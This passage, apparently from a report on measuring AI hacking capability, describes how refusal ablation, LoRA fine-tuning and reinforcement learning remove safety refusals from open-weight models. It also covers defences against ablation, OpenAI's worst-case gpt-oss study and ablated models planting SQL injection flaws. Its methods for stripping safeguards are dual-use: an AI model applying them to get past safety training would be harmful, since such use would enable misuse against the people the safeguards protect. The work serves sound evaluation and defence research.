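An evaluator can apply the formula for x' while the model is running. This doesn't change the stored weights, so the evaluator can switch the edit on for one task and off for the next.

The alternative is to change the weights permanently. The evaluator takes every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream and replaces it with

W' = W − r rᵀ W

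Each column of W is a vector that the matrix can add to the stream. The formula applies the earlier calculation to every column, so a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). The matrix's output is a combination of its columns, so if no column has a component along r, the matrix cannot add one to the stream. Arditi and colleagues show that the two edits are mathematically equivalent. The permanent edit produces an ordinary model file that runs in standard software. They put its computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

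The reversible edit makes it easy to compare the same model with and without its refusals, but the permanent edit is closer to what someone who downloads a model would use.

The equivalence does not hold in some newer designs. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 and recent OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI rescale the output of each part of a layer, number by number, before adding it to the stream. If the rescaling doubles the first number, the cleaned column (0.8, −0.6) becomes (1.6, −0.6), which has a component of 0.48 along r. A permanent edit therefore still lets some of the refusal signal into the stream. When Young corrected one version of the edit for this, refusals fell further on all four affected models, by 19.9 percentage points on Gemma 4 31B. The correction also reduced that model's abilities, leaving its average score on five tests 21.4 points below the unedited model's.

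### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They removed r and gave each model 100 harmful requests to test whether refusal depends on the direction. The edited models refused far fewer of these requests than the unedited models, which had refused nearly all of them. They also tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusal by adding the difference between the averages to the activations while the models handled 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these as well. For example, when asked to list the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B produced a refusal stating that yoga could be dangerous.

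On another set of 159 harmful requests, an edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2%, but an edited Llama 2 7B to only 22.6%. Most of this gap came from the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt tells it to avoid harmful content, and without that prompt the edited model gave harmful answers to 79.9%. Ablation had removed the trained refusals but not the ability to follow an instruction to refuse. An evaluator should therefore check that the test's instructions don't tell the model to refuse requests or avoid harmful content.

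The edit barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. For the largest model in each family, the change was at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse, so the drop may come more from removing refusals than from general damage to the model. None of these tests involves hacking.

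Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists, but they doubt that their method is the best way to find it. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger or later models.

### More than one direction

Later work confirms that a single direction can control refusal in many models, but it does not confirm that only one direction can. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

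Researchers found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions worked badly, especially in smaller models.

Two directions at right angles may belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the other became weaker in later layers, because what a layer adds to the residual stream depends on everything already in it. They therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other this way, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together got past more refusals than removing the standard direction. An evaluator who removes only the standard direction may therefore miss refusals that a more thorough attacker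 would remove.

Different kinds of request also give different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including help with crimes, hate speech, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

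Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that adding one direction leads a model to cite a lack of knowledge, while adding another leads it to cite safety.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful requests that each model no longer refused.

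| Model | Best single-category direction | Direction from all eleven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 87% |

Removing a direction may leave most refusals in place, even if adding it can trigger any refusal. This matters more to an evaluator than how many dimensions refusal has. The requests used to find the direction r should cover the kinds of request in the hacking test, and the evaluator then has to count the refusals that remain on that test.

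A multiple-choice test can give the same results whether or not the ablation worked. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) covers questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Removing the refusal direction made models less likely to refuse open-ended questions but hardly changed their multiple-choice answers.

### Refusals that form during written reasoning

The models in the original experiments started their answers immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which gives them many more chances to refuse.

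Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open-weight reasoning models write five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, and then five answers for each chain. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same chain of reasoning, so whether a model refused was not determined before it began to reason. In a small DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined the outcome. One opening could lead to refusal every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance almost every time. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, tended to move toward refusal or compliance more gradually.

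Ablation made all four models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than it does on older chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the edit from that of the reasoning, using the same small DeepSeek model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. The paper's edit subtracts a fixed multiple of the refusal direction, so it differs slightly from ablation.

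| Edit active during the answer | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew with the edit active | 94% |
| No | Taken from a run with the edit active | 48% |

The reasoning the model wrote without the edit led towards refusal and partly undid the edit. When the model reasoned with the edit active, its reasoning led towards an answer, and about half of the effect remained after the researchers switched the edit off. This result comes from only one model, with 8 billion parameters. But an evaluator who uses the reversible edit, rather than a permanent one that is always on, should probably have it on from the first word of the reasoning. The same may apply to hacking agents, which work from a long record of their own earlier steps.

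### Removing only cybersecurity refusals

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried to remove a model's refusals about hacking while keeping its other refusals. They work for Cracken AI, which wanted such a model for authorised offensive security work.

The method used by Hadetskyi and colleagues depends on the choice of example requests. They compared requests to carry out an attack with educational or defensive questions about the same techniques. The technical subject is in both averages and largely cancels out, so the difference between them should mostly reflect offensive intent. If the harmful examples were about all sorts of crime and the harmless ones about cooking and homework, the difference would reflect refusal in general. Their early attempts with more generic examples had made models comply in every domain.

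The best result came from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the researchers' own set of requests, cybersecurity refusals fell from 100% to 7%, while refusals in five other domains stayed between 44% and 100%. On a set compiled from public benchmarks, the same edit reduced cybercrime refusals only from 88% to 51%, and refusals in the other domains fell by 6 to 24 percentage points.

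Hadetskyi and colleagues saw something like overfitting, in that the edited model complied most readily with requests similar to those used to find the direction. Evaluators may therefore see almost no refusals on their own examples and wrongly assume that the model will now attempt everything. If the model refused as often on a hacking test as on the public set, a 51% refusal rate would leave the full-effort score uncertain by 51 percentage points.

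The real figures may be even higher, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for 31 patterns of typical refusal wording. When Yang and colleagues checked 50 answers from the DeepSeek reasoning model by hand, they found that phrase matching caught 36% of the refusals, while a classifier caught 84%.

Hadetskyi and colleagues also applied their method to 24 models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and edited fewer than half of the layers in each. On average, misinformation refusals fell the most (22.3 percentage points), followed by cybercrime refusals (15.5), and copyright refusals fell the least (8.2). The paper is inconsistent about which refusals fell the most in the most susceptible models. According to a figure caption, it was cybercrime refusals, but according to the text, it was always misinformation refusals. In Kimi K2, cybercrime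 refusals clearly fell the most.

Cyber refusals probably fell so far in susceptible models because the researchers derived the direction from cyber requests, and because cyber refusals seem to be unusually separate from other refusals. In five models, the researchers calculated a direction for each domain. The cyber direction had a similarity of only 0.56 to 0.70 with the others, compared with 0.94 between the directions for illegal goods and violence. Removing a more separate direction should affect other refusals less, which would help explain a selective effect, but Kimi K2 was not one of these five models. The researchers suspect that misinformation refusals are easier to remove.

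Model size did not predict how well the method worked. Refusals fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B, by 1.4 in Qwen3-14B and not at all in Mistral Large. Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the type of safety training the best predictor, but their data make this doubtful. They describe models trained with one reinforcement-learning method as consistently hard to change, yet that group includes Qwen3-8B, one of the easiest to change. Other ablation tools can remove refusals even from Mistral Large, although they do so in every domain at once.

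### Newer models against their predecessors

Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) is a newer method whose developer has claimed that ordinary ablation increasingly fails on the latest models. ARA uses optimisation to adjust the model's matrices until their outputs on harmful requests resemble their outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the outputs on harmless requests fixed. It does this without looking for a refusal direction.

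Young tested the claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each an older release and a newer one. The search effort was the same for every model, and an automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests not used in the search. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based ablation | After ARA |
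|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals became harder to remove in the newer OLMo model but not in the newer Mistral Small. The two unedited OLMo models refused about equally often, but direction-based ablation left far more refusals in the newer one, which fits the developer's claim well. The newer Mistral Small refused more than the older version before ablation and slightly less after it.

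Much of the rest could be due to chance. When Young repeated the search on the small Qwen pair with different random numbers, the refusal rate for the same model and method typically changed by 9.4 points, and once by 25.2. The 14.2-point difference after ARA disappeared. After Young accounted for this variation, the OLMo increase after direction-based ablation was the only result in the table that held up under both statistical models.

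The Gemma result shows why an overall refusal count can mislead someone testing hacking ability. After direction-based ablation, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than Gemma 2's on the 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, but 6.8 points lower on the rest of the set.

The search effort in this study was modest, and others have reduced refusals further. Young also tested eight publicly released ablated versions of the same models, and four of them refused less than the study's best version. For one of the newer models, the public version refused 1.4% of requests, while Young's best version refused 14.0%. The average ability scores of these four public versions stayed within a point of the originals. An evaluator who briefly tries one method and still sees refusals has therefore learned little about how far a patient attacker could reduce them.

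### Defences against ablation

Direction-based ablation fails if the evaluator or attacker estimates the wrong direction. Several recent defences try to cause this error while leaving the model's refusals intact.

One defense against ablation is to disguise the refusal signal. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the matrices that add the signal to the residual stream so that they add small random vectors, called aliases, instead. Truong also edits the matrices that take the stream as input so that they respond to the aliases as they did to the original signal. The model should then refuse as before, but its average activations on harmful and harmless requests no longer differ as obviously.

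On Gemma 2 9B, the defence was only partly successful. Truong measures refusal on a scale where higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to refuse. The undefended model scored 7.1 before ablation and −16.0 after it. The defended model scored −1.3 after ablation, so it kept more of its tendency to refuse but still lost much of it. Even without ablation, the defence lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. The defence did much less harm to Llama 3 8B, but ablation had not worked very well on that model even without the defence. A developer also has to apply the defence before releasing the model, since anyone who has the original weights can ablate those.

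Another defense is to plant false signals. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) uses a few of the model's neurons to produce decoy signals at right angles to the real one. The difference between the averages then points largely at the decoys, so removing it leaves the refusals in place. According to Young, this cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference between the averages altogether. They work at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. They fine-tune the model to reduce the separability of harmful and harmless requests along r:

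separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

The variance measures how widely the activations in a group spread around their average. In the earlier example, the averages along r were 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances are 1, the separability is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4.0 and 3.5, it falls to 0.25/2, or about 0.13. The two groups then overlap almost completely, and the line between their averages carries little information about refusal. The training also rewards the model for refusing and answering the same requests as before, so the model must still represent refusal in some form, but subtracting averages does not find it.

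On Qwen2.5-7B, the INSEP defence reduced the average harm score of answers after standard ablation from 0.80 to 0.05. When an automated search was used to find the best edit, the defence reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.17. Averaged over attacks, INSEP beat six other defences on all eight models in the study, using a measure that combines low harm with useful answers.

These results may overstate how well the defence works. The requests used in the attacks largely overlapped with those used to train the defence, although it also did well in a test with separate requests. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who fine-tunes the defended model, or one who uses optimisation to look for a new direction in it, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. An attacker can also defeat a defence by trying many versions of the edit. Young cites a study of Llama 3.1 8B in which an attacker tried 96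 versions and kept the best. This succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% against the undefended model.

### How a defence can distort a hacking score

If the ablated model still refuses a task, the evaluator can see that the edit has failed. The evaluator can then report the model's ability on that task as unknown or try another method.

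A model that stops refusing but no longer works properly is a worse problem, because its score looks like a measurement of skill. Brugere and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared defences on Qwen2.5-7B. Refusal aliases gave the lowest harm scores of any defence under all four attacks that edit the weights, but only 54% of the model's answers were coherent, so some of the apparent safety came from damage to the model. A hacking test would count such a model's incoherent answers as failed attempts.

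Young also describes a defence that lets an attacker remove the refusals but makes the model give false answers to most hazardous requests. The attempt rate would then be close to 100% and the success rate very low. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator would see that the model had not found the hidden string, but would not know that the model could have found it before the edit.

As with jailbreaks, the evaluator can look for general damage by comparing the original and ablated models' scores on tasks that the original attempts. But this check can miss a defence that falsifies answers only to hazardous requests, because the original model refused most of those.

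An outside evaluator who suspects such a defence can also remove the refusals with a method that does not depend on r, such as fine-tuning, and compare the scores. If the fine-tuned model does much better on the refused tasks, either the ablated model scored below its real ability or fine-tuning added new ability. The developer can avoid this problem by testing the weights from before it added the defence.

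## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and when it adds skill

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until it behaves the way the evaluator wants, either by training it on examples of that behaviour or by rewarding it for that behaviour. This can remove refusals, but it can also make the model better at hacking. The fine-tuned model may then score higher than the original could have, even if the original had never refused.

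### Training a model to comply

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects requests together with compliant answers, and the program changes the weights so that the model finds those answers more likely. For a request *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the program tries to reduce the loss, where p is the probability that the model gives to a token:

loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

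The lower the probability a model assigns to a token in the training example, the more that token adds to the loss. Suppose a model starts its answer with an apology 99% of the time and with the first word of the compliant example only 1% of the time. That first word adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6. A later word to which the model assigns a probability of 50% adds only 0.7. Training therefore tends to push hardest on the point where the model would have refused.

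Evaluators can also use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader rewards compliance, the model gradually stops refusing. Nobody has to write example answers, and the model keeps more of its own way of reasoning.

A training set probably doesn't have to cover every request that a model refuses. Training changes weights that the model uses for all requests, and Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction can control refusal across many subjects. If training weakens the signal along that direction for some requests, it will probably weaken it for others. The model can also already write helpful answers, as it does for harmless requests. It only has to learn to do this more often, which should take far fewer examples than learning a new skill. This explanation is plausible, but the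 evidence for it is indirect.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on harmless, widely used datasets also eroded models' safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful examples. Fine-tuning a model only on harmless security exercises could therefore make it both more skilled and less likely to refuse.

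### How LoRA makes training cheap

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. It takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store several extra numbers for each weight it trains. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose B is the single column (1, 2, 0) and A is the single row (3, 1, 2). Their product is a matrix with the rows (3, 1, 2), (6, 2, 4) and (0, 0, 0), so six trained numbers determine nine changes. The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, is called the rank, and here it is 1.

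The saving is much greater for large matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096 as typical values. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the numbers of trained parameters are:

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

LoRA trains one number for every 256 in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that LoRA can cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. Memory use falls by a factor of three, because the computer still has to hold the original weights. After training, the evaluator can add BA to W₀, so the model runs as fast as the original.

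The disadvantage is that LoRA can make only low-rank changes, but this hardly seems to matter for removing refusals. The permanent form of refusal ablation replaces W with W − r rᵀ W, which is a change of rank 1, with B = −r and A = rᵀ W. So even a rank-1 LoRA applied to the right matrices could in principle reproduce ablation exactly. A rank of 8 allows more complicated changes.

LoRA can weaken safety behaviour more than full fine-tuning. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two on models that take both images and text. With the same training data, the LoRA versions complied with harmful requests more often, although both versions were about equally helpful. The gap closed once the researchers removed the unsafe examples from the data. They suspect that LoRA learns more from a small number of examples, so a few harmful ones have a greater effect.

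### From hundreds of hours to minutes

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most refusals from the largest of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, in whose safety the company had invested heavily. Using one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200, they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model until it refused only about 1% of requests in two sets of harmful prompts. The model kept its abilities on two general benchmarks, so the fine-tuning did no obvious general damage. Neither benchmark measures hacking, so the results don't show how well the fine-tuned model could hack.

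According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard methods removed it from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. One GPU can't process much text in that time, which supports the view that a small amount of training is enough.

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qi et al. (2025) warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such defences are extremely hard to test and can easily look more durable than they are. An evaluator whose fine-tuning fails to remove refusals may therefore have chosen a poor method.

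### Revealing ability and adding it

Training a model to comply reveals ability that its refusals had hidden, while training it on security tasks can add new ability. Both raise the score, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from each.

Take the model that refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 28 of the other 70. After training that includes security exercises, it attempts everything and solves 50. It would be wrong to conclude that refusals had been hiding 22 successes. Let *a* again be the original attempt rate, and *s* and *q* the original success rates on attempted and refused tasks. Training changes *s* to *s*′ and *q* to *q*′. The increase in the score is then

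revealed ability: (1 − *a*) × *q*

plus

added ability: *a* × (*s*′ − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × (*q*′ − *q*)

Suppose the original model refused 30 of 100 tasks and solved 28 of the other 70. Without refusals, it would also have solved 12 of the 30. After training, it solves 15 of the 30 and 35 of the other 70, so its score rises from 28 to 50. Of that 22-point rise, 12 points come from removing refusals and 10 from added skill (7 on the tasks it had always attempted and 3 on those it had refused).

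Both parts matter for safety, but for different attackers. Anyone who can remove the refusals gets the 12 points. To get the other 10, an attacker must also collect suitable exercises and run the training. Someone who jailbreaks a closed model through its public interface can't get those 10.

An evaluator can distinguish removed refusals from added skill with a few extra runs. The most direct check is to train a copy of the model only on harmless compliance data, such as answers to innocent requests that the model refuses out of excessive caution. If that copy solves hacking tasks that the original refused, the original almost certainly had the skill already, because the training contained nothing about hacking. The evaluator still has to count the copy's refusals, because hacking refusals seem to be unusually separate from other refusals and some may survive this training.

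Adding hacking requests to the training data would probably remove more of these refusals, but detailed answers to them could also teach the model hacking skills. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model generates its own answers, but a grader that scores correct answers above merely willing ones still rewards skill as well as compliance.

It also helps to give the same security training to a version of the model that does not refuse, either a helpful-only model or one with its refusals already removed. Any improvement in that version can't be due to fewer refusals. The table continues the example with invented counts of solved tasks.

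| Starting model | Without security training | With security training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 42 |
| Trained only to comply | 40 | 50 |

The original model gains 14 points from the security training, but some of that comes from refusing less, since even training on harmless data can reduce refusals. The compliant version gains 10 points, all from added ability. Before the training, the two models' scores differ by 12 points, which is how much refusals had hidden. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues call this kind of difference between a safeguarded model and a modified one a "safety gap".

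If no such version exists, the evaluator can compare scores on the tasks that the original model never refused. In the example, the model solved 28 of these 70 tasks before training and 35 afterwards, and fewer refusals can't explain that gain. Luck might explain it if the model tried each task only once. The comparison also fails if some of the original model's attempts were deliberately weak, because those were really refusals.

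A model can improve on these tasks without learning anything new about security. It may have already known how to exploit a flaw but given up too early or misused its tools, and practice may have corrected that. In that case the ability was latent, but these habits were hiding it rather than refusals. If the test tasks resemble the training tasks too closely, the model may also have memorised solutions.

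### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI used both kinds of training before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is a poor guide to what an attacker could do by changing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

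Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on harmful skills and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can train an existing one a good deal further. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software to train a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

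The researchers first removed refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some tuning, it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They separately tested this version, which was trained only to comply.

For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in cryptography, reverse engineering, web applications and other areas. The challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no stated difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with common penetration-testing tools already installed.

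The model could also browse the web, where people publish solutions to old challenges. To prevent cheating, the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, list websites with solutions, and then blocked them. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's hidden string and, in most cases, any page that contained the challenge's name, and they saw no cheating.

The final test used professional-level challenges that the model had not trained on. The researchers used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They removed a few of its challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

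They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the agent had to break into an online shop and move between several machines, using leaked passwords and other weaknesses.

### What the training changed

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The researchers used the ordinary public version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, so refusals can't have lowered its score by much.

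No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, none did. The unaided test was too hard to be informative, because a model that had become twice as good at the early steps of an attack would still have scored zero.

The original gpt-oss never refused any of the hacking tests, so training it to comply could not uncover ability that refusals had hidden. The small gain on the professional challenges, if real, was therefore added ability. For the same reason, the study provides hardly any evidence on how much hacking ability refusals can hide.

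The biology results were very different. On a test that asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the trained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology improvements to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Training on biology seems to have mattered less, and the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill.

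Browsing was of little use for hacking. Even after training, gpt-oss did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output, guessing the answer or abandoning a promising approach, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on 264 more exercises did not fix these problems.

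They also tried some other ways to raise the score:

- They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions written by a forerunner of o3, which did not help. Having gpt-oss put the solutions in its own words first did not help either.
- They had the model propose several next steps and choose the best, which helped a little.
- They estimated how far the model could get by trying again and again.

For the estimate, they used a version of the formula for repeated attempts, where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *k* the number of attempts:

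share solved at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so each further attempt helps less. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for an attacker who uses their own computers to search public source code for flaws, but one who made hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably be noticed.

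Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) only in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, but often by a small margin, and on most tests at least one of the others came close to the original gpt-oss or beat it. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This bias makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, which was not in OpenAI's interest. But because the study didn't compare the models on hacking, it can't show whether gpt-oss gave attackers a better hacking model than they could already download.

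OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release added only a small risk, but warned that their measurements were noisy. Their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm as "limited" in its abstract.

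Wallace and colleagues caution that judging each release only against the models already available could miss a gradual increase in risk. Several developers could each add a little and together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level, without any single release looking like a large step. Their hacking result also applies only to a model from 2025. Later open-weight models are much better at long tasks, so a similar amount of security training might have a larger or smaller effect on them.

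### Who chose the attacker?

OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the imagined attacker, the training methods, the tests and the threshold. It also invited outside criticism. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One urgent recommendation was to measure refusals before and after fine-tuning and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for the version trained only to comply.

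For METR's review, OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's public account. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but states that its conclusions did not change.

The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a legitimate company might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the result, which others could then misuse. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned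 model came to them.

The best reply to the charge that OpenAI imagined a convenient attacker is that the attacker's budget was large. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, and the imagined attacker could spend about that much on computing. Few criminals have that much money to spend on training, let alone OpenAI's software and experience. But a government could spend far more and would have its own hacking experts to produce the training data.

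Better training methods are harder to rule out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were limited and included no real, previously unknown flaws. Their agent also had a simple set of tools, although earlier research found that agents do better when they can keep track of their progress and delegate parts of a task to other agents. None of the alternatives they tried raised the hacking score by more than four percentage points, but they describe their work on some of them as brief, and all of it used 2025 methods.

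OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that its hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or training could raise them substantially. That is hard to reconcile with calling the study a worst-case estimate. The results show what one capable team achieved with the methods it tried before the release. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, using methods developed after OpenAI's tests, and the paper includes no estimate of how much those methods might raise the results.

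## What happens to hacking ability once refusals are removed

To measure how much hacking ability refusals hide, researchers need a model that refuses hacking tasks (OpenAI's gpt-oss does not), a task with checkable results, and scores from before and after they remove the refusals. Few studies have all three. Showing that an edited model now answers harmful requests is much easier, but its answers can still be useless to an attacker.

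### A skill hidden by refusals

The clearest measurement is of a modest skill, planting a well-known flaw in a working program. The flaw allows an attack called SQL injection. Many websites put what a visitor types into a database query. If the program pastes that text straight into the query, an attacker can type database commands in place of a username, and the database will run them.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) told models to rewrite 70 safe Python programs (20 web applications and 50 short snippets) so that each was open to SQL injection. They tested the original and ablated versions of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of open-weight programming models. They gave each version every request three times, which produced 1,260 answers in total. The table compares the results.

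| Model | Programs | Refused | Valid code | Flaw planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Web applications | 0% → 2% | 100% → 93% | 32% → 25% |
| 3B | Snippets | 7% → 0% | 85% → 95% | 50% → 48% |
| 7B | Web applications | 73% → 0% | 25% → 100% | 22% → 90% |
| 7B | Snippets | 5% → 0% | 95% → 97% | 94% → 89% |
| 14B | Web applications | 100% → 0% | 0% → 95% | 0% → 88% |
| 14B | Snippets | 100% → 0% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 97% |

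An evaluator who took the original models' scores on the web applications as a measure of skill would have ranked the smallest and weakest model first. It planted the flaw 32% of the time, the middle one 22% and the largest never. After ablation, both larger models succeeded about nine times in ten.

The largest model almost certainly had this skill before the edit, because ablation removes something from the weights and gives the model no examples to learn from. Its rate of valid code rose from 0% to 95% or more because its earlier refusals had contained no code, not because it became a better programmer.

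The web applications that the 7B model refused to attack were no harder for it than the ones it attempted. Over the three runs, the original model refused 44 times and succeeded in 13 of its 16 attempts (81%). The ablated version succeeded 54 times out of 60. Even if it succeeded in all 16 cases that the original attempted, it must also have succeeded in at least 38 of the 44 that the original refused (86%). The similar difficulty isn't surprising, since every program needed much the same edit, whereas a real hacking test mixes easy and hard tasks.

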